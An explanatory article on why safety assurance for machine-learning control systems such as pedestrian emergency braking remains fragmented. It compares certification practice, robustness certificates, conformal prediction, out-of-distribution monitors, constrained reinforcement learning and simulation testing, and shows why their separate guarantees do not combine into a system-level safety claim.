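# Why the safety assurance of machine-learning control systems remains fragmented

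## Machine-learning control systems and what certification asks of them

A machine-learning control system is a physical system run by a feedback loop with at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. The learned component is usually a neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic governed by many adjustable numbers called weights. Examples include cars that brake by themselves, aircraft that steer clear of other aircraft, and drones that pick their own landing sites. A mistake in such a system can kill people, so its makers have to produce assurance, which is justified confidence that the system meets its safety requirements. Many of them also need certification, which is formal acceptance of the system by an authority or an independent assessor.

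Engineers developed the usual assurance methods for software that people write line by line. Researchers have since added many techniques for learned components, including new kinds of testing, mathematical proof and monitoring in service. In their October 2026 research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argue that these assurance practices are fragmented and give insufficient support for guarantees about a whole system. They say each technique yields useful evidence, but none of it automatically implies that the complete system is safe. Because the paper proposes future work and does not survey what manufacturers do, its claim needs checking against the techniques themselves.

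### A car that brakes for pedestrians

In a car with pedestrian automatic emergency braking, a computer repeats four steps many times a second. First, it senses the road through a camera and a radar, which measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects its signal. Second, it estimates whether a person is ahead, where she is and how soon the car will reach her. Third, it decides whether to brake. Fourth, if it has decided to brake and the driver has not, it applies the brakes. Braking slows the car, so the camera's next image differs from the one it would otherwise have taken. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's actions change what it senses next.

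In most such cars the learned component sits in the estimating step. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents SMIRK, an open demonstrator of this kind that brakes for pedestrians in an industry-grade simulator. Its detector is a version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a network that divides each image into a grid of cells. Each cell predicts boxes around possible objects, a confidence score for each box, and what the box contains. Hand-written code can do much of the rest, such as dividing the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision.

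Learned components can also select control actions. One published design for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft uses a neural network of about 3 megabytes, instead of 2 gigabytes of lookup tables, to choose the turn the aircraft should make.

The closed loop makes timing matter as much as accuracy. At 45 miles an hour, a car covers about 20 metres each second and needs about 25 metres to stop under firm braking on a dry road (8 metres per second squared). Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. If the detector finds her at once, the car stops short of her, but if it finds her half a second later, the car travels 10 metres before braking and hits her at about 20 miles an hour. A test that scores images one at a time could give both detectors almost the same score, because both found the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues therefore tested the braking as well as the detector, since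 tests of the model alone miss many safety violations.

Whether a detector is good enough also depends on where and when people use the car. Engineers therefore state an operational domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds and traffic in which the system has to work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately minimal, but production cars have to work in a wider range of conditions. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, adopted a rule that requires pedestrian braking on new light vehicles. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness and brake for them at up to 45 miles an hour. In November 2026 the regulator proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited preliminary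 tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light.

Darkness is a familiar cause of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A detector trained mostly on daytime pictures may do well on a test set of daytime pictures but badly on an unlit road.

### The conventional route to approval

The route starts with hazards, the conditions of a system that can lead to harm. The braking car has two obvious ones. It may fail to brake for a person, or it may brake hard for nothing and be hit from behind. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a November 2026 report for the US trucking trade, describes 18 complaints about trucks of one make that braked with no obstacle in the road, sometimes stopping completely in the travel lane. Truck drivers have blamed other false activations on the shadow of an overpass and on guardrails in a curve.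 Hazards like these can arise with or without a learned component. A system that brakes on weaker evidence will miss fewer people but stop for more shadows.

The next step is to assess severity. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a working group of aerospace, rail and car companies, describes the procedure for aircraft equipment. Engineers work out what would happen if each function were lost and grade the outcome on a scale from no safety effect to catastrophic. The grade affects the architecture, such as whether the function needs a duplicate. It also determines the assurance level, which sets how rigorous development must be and in aviation runs from E (no effect) to A (catastrophic). For a highly critical function such as flight control on a large transport aircraft, no single failure may cause its loss, and the rate of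 loss may not exceed one per billion hours.

Standards grade the rigour of development as well as failure rates because software fails differently from hardware. Hardware breaks at random, so engineers can measure how often it fails. Software faults are systematic, meaning that the same input under the same conditions produces the same wrong output until somebody changes the code. A failure rate is hard to estimate for mistakes that nobody has found yet. Standards therefore regulate how developers specify, review and test software, on the principle that stricter rules leave fewer mistakes.

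Engineers derive safety requirements from the hazards. For the braking car, one requirement might be that the system shall begin full braking for a pedestrian in its path while the time to collision is still above 1.3 seconds, roughly the threshold calculated above for 45 miles an hour. The team then breaks this down into requirements for the radar, the detector and the brake controller, and then for individual pieces of code. It keeps a record linking each requirement to the hazard it addresses and to the design, code and tests that implement and check it. Engineers call this traceability. They can use the record to find requirements that still need code, as well as code that meets no requirement and may be dangerous.

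Finally, the team submits the evidence to an assessor. The assessment procedure differs between industries, such as cars and aircraft. In European rail, which is a strict case, an independent expert examines the safety demonstration and can ask for more evidence if they are not confident enough in it.

Engineers commonly draw the whole process as a V. The left arm runs down from a description of how people will use the system, including the operational domain, through requirements and architecture to detailed design. Implementation is at the bottom. The right arm runs up through tests of single units, then the integrated parts, then the complete system. Each level on the right checks the work at the same height on the left.

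The V contains two kinds of checking, and the difference matters a good deal for learned components. Verification checks whether the system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements were right for the intended use. If the requirements for the braking car mention only people on foot, a car that does not brake for wheelchair users could pass verification, and the omission would emerge only in validation. Borg and colleagues explain how the standard that car makers use for hazards of this type applies the two terms. In verification, the team tests scenarios it already knows to be hazardous. In validation, it searches for unknown hazardous scenarios, adds any it finds to the known list, and estimates how likely drivers are to encounter those that remain unknown. If that residual risk is too high, the team must modify the function and repeat the process.

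### What learning does to the requirements

Everything in the V-model depends on written requirements, and a learned component has few of them. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour of such a component comes from training rather than from statements of what it shall do.

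These statements are hard to write down, as Delseny and colleagues show with the word "pedestrian". A dictionary defines it as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but "person" leads to "human", and further definitions still give a programmer nothing to check against an array of pixels. They concede that every non-mathematical definition has this problem. It is more serious in machine learning because developers use it precisely for tasks where the concept is far removed from the raw data.

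In practice, a team trains the network on many images with the pedestrians marked, and the marks stand in for the missing definition. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset must therefore count as part of the specification (the statement of required behaviour against which engineers check the system) and meet the same standards of correctness, completeness and consistency. They add that it must represent the operational domain, which nobody can demonstrate without knowing how often each kind of pedestrian, light and weather occurs on real roads. The network can also learn things from the dataset that the team did not intend, and the white paper leaves open how to find them.

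Some requirements end up where an assessor might not look for them. Borg and colleagues chose among candidate models for SMIRK using a fitness function, a formula that combines several performance measures into one score. They found that this formula encoded essential trade-offs and that the whole project team had to agree on it. In a conventional project, a decision about how many false alarms to accept for each pedestrian saved would be written as a requirement, traced to a hazard and signed off.

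### What it does to assurance levels

Assurance levels work for software because its faults are systematic and disciplined work can remove them. A trained model, however, generalises from a sample, so some of its outputs will be wrong even if every engineer followed every rule. Delseny and colleagues argue that existing software standards, which deal only with systematic errors, do not apply to such models as they stand.

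They distinguish three situations by comparing the model's error with the system's acceptable risk. If the model's error is far below the acceptable risk, ordinary engineering mistakes dominate and the existing standards are enough. If the two are of similar size, the team has to control both together. If the model's error is far above the acceptable risk, stricter development rules will not help enough, and an independent mechanism elsewhere in the system has to catch the errors. A camera-based pedestrian detector very probably belongs in this last group, since even good detectors miss people in single images far more often than a car can be allowed to hit them. An assessor can then learn rather little about the car's safety from the detector's assurance level.

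### What it does to traceability and coverage

In hand-written code, an engineer can point to the line that compares the time to collision with 1.3 seconds and name the requirement it implements. A neural network has no such line for "recognise a child between parked cars". If the network has this ability, it is spread across a great many weights that are also used to recognise adults, cyclists and lamp posts. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that people cannot interpret these weights, which limits how far anyone can link requirements to the implementation.

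European aviation guidance offers a partial substitute for traditional traceability. It adds a second V for data and training beneath the usual V of the development process, forming a W. Under the guidance, developers should also document how they produced each version of the model, starting from the raw data. After an incident, an investigator could use this record to discover that the training set contained hardly any images of children at dusk. But the record shows only where the weights came from, not what each part of the implementation is for, as traditional traceability does.

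Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run, is even less useful for neural networks. When tests written from the requirements leave some lines unrun, engineers learn that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there. This works for hand-written software because it branches, with one path for a failed sensor, for example, and another for normal driving. A neural network puts every image through essentially the same multiplications and additions, and only the numbers differ. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage. One photograph of an empty street would be enough, even though it would not test whether the detector can find a pedestrian.

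Researchers have tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks by counting something other than lines of code. The best-known measure, neuron coverage, counts the neurons (the network's small computing units) that respond strongly to at least one test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats it as a variant of statement coverage in ordinary software. According to that paper, such tests can reveal some systematic errors, but structural criteria don't account for the model's statistical inferences. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which higher neuron coverage did not necessarily expose more faults.

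Later measures have problems too. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that a state-of-the-art criterion from 2023 departs from basic principles of coverage. One is monotonicity, which means that adding a test should never lower the score. Another is that the order in which tests are run should not change the score. An assessor deciding when a manufacturer has tested enough can hardly rely on a score without these properties.

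Without structure to guide them, testers choose tests based on the inputs. For ordinary software, they divide the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and test a few from each, but nobody has a good way to divide images into such classes. Testing every input is possible only for small problems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes networks with discretised inputs, where developers can test every input and compare each output with a formal specification of the correct one. For colour images of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour, the number of possible inputs has more than two million digits.

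Large-scale testing also needs an oracle, some means of knowing the correct answer for each test. People can label images by hand, but this is slow. An automatic oracle for whether an image contains a pedestrian would itself be a pedestrian detector, most likely a learned one. Simulation avoids this circularity because the program that draws the scene records the pedestrian's position, but the engineer must still show that the simulated street resembles a real one closely enough. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues listed coverage measures, credit for simulated tests and the point at which testing may stop among the open problems. The criticisms of coverage from 2026 suggest that at least the problem of coverage measures remains open.

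### Five views on what should join the evidence

The remedies for these problems come from separate fields. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes researchers from different communities who are only beginning to address safety, each from their own perspective. Specialists in formal methods analyse whether a system meets stated requirements, while machine-learning theorists work on guarantees for the learning itself. To put the braking car on the road, a manufacturer would need to combine both kinds of results, and others, into a single safety argument for the car.

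There are five main views on how to show that a machine-learning control system is safe. The first is that engineers should use formal verification to prove that the learned controller, together with a mathematical model of the vehicle, stays safe for every input in a defined set. Supporters of the second, runtime assurance, would leave the learned component unproven and add a monitor that hands control to a trusted fallback when the system is about to cross a limit. A third group wants contracts that state what each component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, so that engineers can derive the safety of the whole system from its parts. A fourth would collect evidence of every kind in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The fifth view is that engineers should judge whether the system is safe enough by its operating record,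 measured as the number of accidents over a sufficient distance or time.

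## What each safety technique guarantees

Supporters of all five views draw on the same set of techniques for learned components. Each technique comes with a guarantee, but one guarantee may hold for a single camera image, another for a whole drive, and another only on average over many drives. The guarantees also depend on assumptions, and a manufacturer who used them to argue that the braking car is safe would have to show that those assumptions hold on real roads.

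### Robustness certificates

A change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network classify an image differently. Attackers can search for such changes, and sensor noise may produce them by accident. A robustness certificate is a proof that no small change to one particular image x will alter the answer of the classifier g, meaning that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ of size at most ε. Researchers often measure this size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

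Randomised smoothing can produce such certificates for large networks of any design. It builds a smoothed classifier from the original network. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of it, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common answer. If 90% of the noisy copies are classified as "pedestrian", a slight change to the image cannot overturn that majority, because the noise is much larger than the change and the noisy copies of the two images are mostly alike.

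Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a change to an image can be without altering the majority answer. Let p be the probability of the most common answer when the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Among all classifiers that would produce this p, the one whose majority answer is easiest to change divides the possible images with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. For this classifier, a change of size r lowers the probability of the top answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This probability stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is therefore the certified radius. If p is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.64. The values of p and σ alone do not guarantee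 a larger radius.

For a large network, nobody can compute p exactly either, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. Their procedure classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the top answer, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that answer occurs. It then calculates from this count a lower limit for p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the limit is above one half, the procedure returns the answer and its radius. Otherwise it abstains. They tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. At a radius of 0.5, their best classifier gave a correct and certified answer for 49% of the test images, and at a radius of 3 the figure was 12%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, during which a car at 45 miles an hour travels more than two kilometres.

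*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) moves nearly all of this work to before deployment. It runs 10,000 noisy copies of each training image through the network and trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the result of the vote from the clean image. The surrogate may overestimate the majority, so the method subtracts a fixed correction chosen on held-out images. In tests on four image collections, one run of the surrogate replaced 10,000 runs of the original network, and the share of images with a correct and certified answer fell by at most 0.84 percentage points. On the collection with the lowest scores, that share was 27.43% for the surrogate and 27.98% for full sampling.

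However, these figures allow a failure probability of 25% for both the surrogate and full sampling, so up to a quarter of the surrogate's certificates could rest on a smaller majority than estimated. A safety argument would need a much stricter setting. Park and colleagues also ran settings down to 1%, but stricter settings require a larger correction, so fewer images receive a certificate.

The radii are also small compared with the changes that images undergo on a road. Raising every colour value in a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph by one step out of 255 makes a change of size 1.5 or so, which people would not see. That is three times the radius at which Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images. Dusk, rain or a dirty lens changes the picture far more. The certificate does not cover those conditions, though the network may still give the right answer in them.

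Even within its radius, a certificate shows only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If the network mistakes a child in a dark coat for a bollard in nearly all the noisy copies, smoothing will certify the mistake with a large radius. Researchers can exclude such mistakes from their scores because the test images are labelled, but a car has no labels for what its camera sees.

### Calibration and conformal prediction

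Most detectors attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each answer. Engineers call the scores calibrated if they match how often the detector is right, so that P(correct | score = p) = p. They check this on labelled data by grouping answers with similar scores and counting how many are correct. If a person detector is calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 boxes it scores near 0.9 should contain a person. Neural networks often fail these checks, and in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn that a model can deliver wrong outputs with high confidence. Engineers often correct the scores by dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They choose the constant using labelled images that the network did not see in training.

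Calibration describes average accuracy, so a calibrated detector can still be unreliable for a particular group. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 boxes a score of 0.9. Of these, 900 show adults, and the detector is right about 95% of them. The other 100 show children, and it is right about only 45%. It is right about 900 boxes overall, so the score is perfectly calibrated, but a braking system that relied on it would treat detections of children as twice as reliable as they are.

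Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers, C(X). It guarantees that the set contains the true answer Y with at least a chosen probability, P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α. For the braking car, the set might be "pedestrian" alone or "pedestrian or lamp post", and a cautious rule is to brake whenever the set includes "pedestrian". The guarantee holds for any model, but a poor model needs larger sets.

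To build the sets, an engineer puts aside n labelled examples that the model was not trained on, called the calibration set. For each example, she calculates an error score, such as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. She then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new image, the set contains every answer whose error score is no higher than the threshold. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

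If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others, the error score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. So at least 95% of the time, the score falls in the first 95 places and the set contains the true answer. Park and colleagues used the same ranking rule to choose the correction for their surrogate.

The argument requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering the calibration images and the new image would not change their joint probability. A detector calibrated on daytime images and used at night does not meet this condition. As with calibration, the 95% is an average over inputs, so the sets might include the true answer for nearly all adults but far fewer children.

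In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) put conformal prediction inside a control loop. They simulated a small wheeled robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A network classified each camera image into one of 15 states, which combined five ranges of distance from the line with three ranges of heading. The team collected 5,500 images with the robot at random positions and used 825 of them (15%) for calibration. For 99.5% coverage, the ranking rule would set the threshold at the 822nd of the 825 scores, so the threshold would depend on a handful of the hardest images.

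In the experiment, the robot could take only actions that were acceptable for every state in the predicted set. Scarbro and colleagues tried coverage of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. They used a model checker, a program that computes probabilities from a mathematical model of the system, to calculate how runs of up to 30 steps would end. With higher coverage, the robot was less likely to fail by leaving the taxiway or turning too far. But the sets were also larger, so the robot more often got stuck because no action was acceptable for every state. At 95% coverage, it could be more likely to complete its runs than a robot without conformal sets, but at the higher levels it was less likely to.

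The coverage guarantee did not apply to these runs. The calibration images came from random positions, whereas a moving robot reaches its positions through its own actions, and limiting those actions changes where it goes. The images it captures are therefore not exchangeable with the calibration images. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images from the restricted robot, recalibrating on them and repeating the cycle. They leave to future work the question of whether this would establish a safety guarantee.

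### Detection of unfamiliar inputs

Calibration and conformal prediction both depend on familiar data, so engineers want a warning when the data become unfamiliar. Out-of-distribution detection techniques are meant to provide it.

A network can be unfamiliar with an input that the system should be able to handle. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with a traffic-sign reader for the European market. A rare European sign lies inside the reader's operational domain, unlike a Chinese sign, but the network may not have learned it from the few training images that show it. A network can also fail to learn a sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Hodge and colleagues class the change from day to night as covariate shift, which means that the frequency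 of inputs, p(x), changes but the correct labels for a given input, p(y|x), do not. For example, the correct label for a person is the same in the dark as in daylight.

A detector for unfamiliar inputs calculates a score s(x) for each input image and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The score might be one minus the network's highest class probability, or the distance between the network's internal response to the image and its responses to training images. An engineer runs familiar images through the detector and sets τ so that only a small share of their scores, say 5%, exceed it. She then knows roughly how often the detector will raise a false alarm on images of that kind.

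An engineer can't reliably estimate what share of unfamiliar inputs a detector will miss, because she can only test it on the kinds she has thought of. A detector that catches 95% of deer may catch far fewer overturned lorries. Published miss rates therefore apply only to the collections of inputs on which researchers measured them.

The false-alarm rate is a practical problem because cameras take so many pictures. At 10 frames a second, a camera produces 36,000 frames an hour. If 5% of them cause false alarms, the car gets 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. If one frame in a thousand is truly unfamiliar and the detector catches 95% of those, it raises about 34 justified alarms an hour, so fewer than 2% of all alarms are real. To cut false alarms to one an hour, the engineer would have to lower the rate from 5% to about 0.003%, which would usually make the detector miss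 more unfamiliar frames.

Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so false alarms come in bursts and cause fewer than 1,800 separate interruptions. The engineer can also ignore any alarm that lasts less than half a second, but this delays the response to real hazards by half a second, which was enough to cause a collision in the earlier example.

Many alarms that correctly flag unfamiliar data would also be useless. Ferreira and colleagues point out that unfamiliar data can be safe and familiar data dangerous. A person detector trained in summer may recognise people in winter coats, and it will still miss some people in T-shirts. The researchers recommend judging a monitor by how well it catches wrong predictions, which is hard in service because it requires knowing the right answer. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and explain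 that true labels are often unavailable after deployment, so teams use changes in the data as a proxy for performance.

A simpler sensor cannot easily determine the right response. Ferreira and colleagues note that a laser can detect something ahead but cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow down a little. Stopping for every object would keep pedestrians safe but make the car hard to use.

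### Reinforcement learning with a cost limit

Robustness certificates, conformal sets and alarms concern how a network interprets its input. When a network also chooses the actions, engineers can try to build safety into its training. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action, and the training program adjusts the controller to collect as much reward as possible. A controller that is rewarded only for reaching its destination quickly may learn to pass very close to pedestrians.

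Safe reinforcement learning often adds a separate number, the cost, which counts undesirable events such as close passes. The training program then has to solve this problem:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

Here E is the expected value, the average over all the runs the controller might have, and d is a limit the engineers choose. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) lists it among the methods for making learned controllers robust. A common way to solve it is to train the controller to maximise the reward minus a weight times the cost. The program raises the weight when the average cost in a batch of runs is above d and lowers it when the average is below d.

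A limit on the average does not limit each trip. Suppose the limit, d, is an average of 0.1 close passes per trip. A controller that makes one close pass in every ten trips meets it, but so does one that makes none in 99 trips and ten in the hundredth, perhaps because that trip goes past a school. The limit on the average does imply a weak limit on bad trips. Since the number of close passes cannot be negative, the share of trips with k or more is at most d/k, so at most 1% of trips can have ten or more.

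Engineers can tighten this by choosing a different cost. If a run costs 1 when it includes a collision and 0 when it does not, the average cost is the probability of a collision in a run. But d must then be tiny. If the acceptable probability were one in a billion, training on ten million simulated runs would most likely produce no collisions, even if the controller had ten times the acceptable collision probability. Some researchers instead limit the average cost of the worst few per cent of runs, which penalises rare disasters more heavily but is still an average.

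The cost limit applies to a controller that solves the stated problem in the environment the problem describes. Training usually finds only an approximate solution. The controller may also exceed the limit many times while learning, so it is often trained in simulation. El Mabsout describes the resulting sim-to-real gap, a difference between simulated and real dynamics that can make a trained controller fail outside the simulator. If the simulated tyres grip wet leaves better than real ones do, the real average cost may be well above d.

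Another approach is to forbid dangerous actions, either during learning or in service. Scarbro and colleagues proved a bound for this approach when the controller always knows its true state. They allow an action only if the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps would be at most λ with the safest possible behaviour afterwards. If the controller starts in a safe state and always has an allowed action, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. This bound limits the probability of a bad run rather than an average cost, but it is loose. For λ = 0.1, the strictest value in their experiments, it allows a 96% probability of failure within 30 steps.

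### Testing in simulation and the search for failures

Simulation lets engineers test the whole closed loop, including braking, without endangering anyone. The simplest method is to draw scenarios at random, run the system in each and count the failures. If each scenario is as likely in the test as in real use, and the simulator is realistic, the share of failures estimates the real failure rate, and engineers can calculate a margin of error. But random testing is inefficient for rare failures. If one scenario in a million ends in a collision, a thousand random tests have a 99.9% chance of showing none.

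Engineers also search for failures directly. They first define a margin, a number that is positive when the system meets a requirement and negative when it does not. In El Mabsout's example, the requirement is that |x| stay below 200, so the margin is 200 − |x|. An optimisation program then changes the scenario step by step to reduce the margin.

For the braking car, the margin could be the distance between the car and the pedestrian when the car stops. In the earlier example, the car stops 5 metres from her if the detector finds her at once, so a delay of t seconds leaves 5 − 20t metres. A search program would try a few delays, move towards the longer ones because they give smaller margins, and find that the car hits her once the delay exceeds a quarter of a second. Real searches vary many things at once, such as the pedestrian's speed, her clothes and the angle of the sun.

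The same kind of search also works on recorded data. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, applied it to networks that predict where other vehicles will go. One of their datasets covers cars trying to enter German roundabouts in front of another car. Their program made small changes to the entering car's past movements in the direction that increased the prediction error. It kept the altered path physically drivable and, in the mildest test, limited the change to 25 centimetres.

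On the original recordings, the average prediction error was 0.12 metres for a network called Trajectron++ and 0.54 metres for another, ADAPT. After the 25-centimetre changes, the error rose to 4.99 metres for Trajectron++ and 0.66 metres for ADAPT. An engineer who compared the two on ordinary test data would have chosen Trajectron++, which is far less accurate under attack.

Schumann and colleagues then tried randomised smoothing as a defence, averaging the predictions for 20 noisy copies of each path. Their best version for Trajectron++, which also used noise during training, cut the error under attack to 0.49 metres but raised the error on the original recordings from 0.12 to 0.38 metres. Without the noisy training, stronger noise of the same kind raised the error under attack to 10.6 metres. These are errors measured under one kind of attack, not certified limits, so another search might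 find larger ones. They also concern only predictions, and whether a wrong prediction leads to a crash depends on what the car does next.

When a search finds a failure, engineers have proof that the system can fail in the simulator or on the recorded data, and they can study and fix that failure. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence of safety, because it may not have tested the scenarios in which the system fails. The share of failures in a search also doesn't show how often the system would fail on the road, since the search favours difficult scenarios. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each scenario by how often it occurs in real use, if they know those frequencies.

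### Explanation methods

An explanation method helps engineers see why a network gave a particular answer. For images, the usual output is an attribution map, which marks the pixels that contributed most to the result. If the map for "pedestrian" highlights the stripes of a crossing rather than the person on it, the detector may miss people who cross elsewhere. Engineers can then test for that failure, but the map does not establish a maximum error rate for the detector.

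Explanations can also be unstable, so that a tiny change to the image produces a different map. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this with the smoothing method of Cohen and colleagues. It treats the map as a set of labels, one for each pixel, and certifies pixel by pixel that the labels stay the same when the image changes slightly. This guarantees that the explanation is stable, but not that it is faithful to what the network does. For example, a method that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable without explaining anything about the network.

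### The guarantees side by side

The table also has rows for formal verification and runtime assurance.

| Technique | What the guarantee is about | Unit | Main assumption | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness certificate | The answer stays the same for all changes up to a given size | Per input | The change stays within the radius; with smoothing, a small chance of error remains | Whether the answer is right; larger changes such as dusk or rain |
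| Calibration | Confidence scores match how often the answers are right | On average, over answers with the same score | New data resemble the labelled data used for the check | Errors in single cases or in small groups |
| Conformal prediction | The set of answers contains the true one | On average, over inputs | New data and calibration data are exchangeable | Which inputs the errors fall on; what the system should do with a large set |
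| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | The share of familiar inputs that cause false alarms | On average, over familiar inputs | The familiar sample matches normal use | Misses on kinds of input that nobody collected; wrong answers on familiar inputs |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | Expected cost stays at or below d | On average, over runs | Training solved the problem, and real dynamics match those in training | The cost of any single run |
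| Random testing in simulation | An estimate of the failure rate, with a margin of error | On average, over runs | The simulator is realistic, and scenarios are as frequent as in real use | Failures too rare to appear in the sample |
| Failure search | A specific failure exists | Per run | The simulator or the recorded data represent the real situation | How often failures occur; whether others exist when the search finds none |
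| Explanation methods | Usually no guarantee; with smoothing, the map stays the same for small changes | Per input | The change stays within the radius | Whether the map is faithful to the network or the answer is right |
| Formal verification | A stated property holds for every input in a defined set | Per input for a network; per run for a closed loop | The mathematical model matches the real system | Inputs outside the set; requirements that nobody stated |
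| Runtime assurance | The system stays within stated limits | Per run | The monitor has correct information, and the fallback can act in time | Hazards that the limits leave out; how often the fallback interrupts normal operation |

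## Why separate guarantees do not add up

A safety requirement for the braking car would limit how often it hits people per hour of driving. To show that the car meets this requirement, an engineer has to convert guarantees about images or simulated runs into a statement about hours on real roads, and then combine what she knows about the detector, the controller and the brakes. This is difficult because the guarantees use different units, they weaken as a drive goes on, the car's own actions change the data, and information gets lost between components.

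### From frames to hours

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 1 frame out of 1,000, and the camera takes 10 frames a second. A single miss does little harm because the next frame arrives a tenth of a second later. But ten misses in a row delay braking by a second, twice the delay that caused a collision in the earlier example. To estimate how often this happens, the engineer divides an hour into 3,600 one-second windows and assumes, for simplicity, that a pedestrian is in front of the car in all of them.

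Two detectors that each miss 1 frame in 1,000 can produce very different numbers of dangerous events, depending on how their misses are correlated. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing all ten frames in a window is 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. With 3,600 windows an hour, the expected number of dangerous events is about 3.6 × 10⁻²⁷ an hour. If the misses are fully correlated, the detector misses either all ten frames in a window or none, so the probability per window is 0.001 and the expected number is 3.6 an hour.

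Real detectors fall in between. The cause of a miss, such as a dark coat or a low sun, usually lasts longer than a tenth of a second, so one miss makes another more likely. If a miss follows a miss half the time, the probability for a window is 0.001 × 0.5⁹, and a dangerous event happens about once in 142 hours. If it follows nine times out of ten, there are 1.4 events an hour. The limit for losing flight control on a large aircraft is one event in a billion hours. To meet it, a miss could follow another no more than about 9% of the time. The engineer can estimate how often one miss follows another from video, but not from a test set of unrelated photographs.

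Pedestrians are in front of a car for only a small part of most drives. If they were there for ten seconds an hour, all these rates would fall by a factor of 360. That reduction is very small compared with the factor of 10^27 between the independent and fully correlated cases.

Differences in units cause a similar problem. A robustness certificate covers changes in pixel values up to a set limit, whereas the car's requirements are stated in metres and seconds. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel. A pixel limit large enough to cover such a change would be too loose to be useful.

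One method expresses the uncertainty in physical terms, as a range of joint angles for a simulated arm with two links. It calculates how the picture of each link turns and shifts over that range, which gives a lowest and highest value for every pixel. It then carries these limits through the neural network and the equations of motion to find every position the arm could reach next. The result is in degrees, like the original uncertainty. However, the method needs an exact rule for how the image changes when the arm moves, and although such a rule exists for a drawing of an arm, nobody has one for a scene like a street at dusk.

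### From one step to a whole drive

Conformal prediction has a similar problem with time. Suppose that at each step the predicted set contains the true answer with 95% probability, and a run lasts 100 steps, or ten seconds at 10 frames a second. The usual way to limit the probability of error over the whole run is the union bound, under which the probability of at least one error is no higher than the sum of the error probabilities at each step. Here that sum is 100 × 5%, or 500%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

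The share of error-free runs cannot be calculated from a 95% per-step success rate alone, because it also depends on how the errors are distributed across runs. Suppose each run has 100 steps. If all the errors fall in 5% of runs, which fail at every step, the other 95% of runs are error-free. If errors are independent, only about 0.6% of runs are error-free. If every run contains exactly five errors, no run is error-free.

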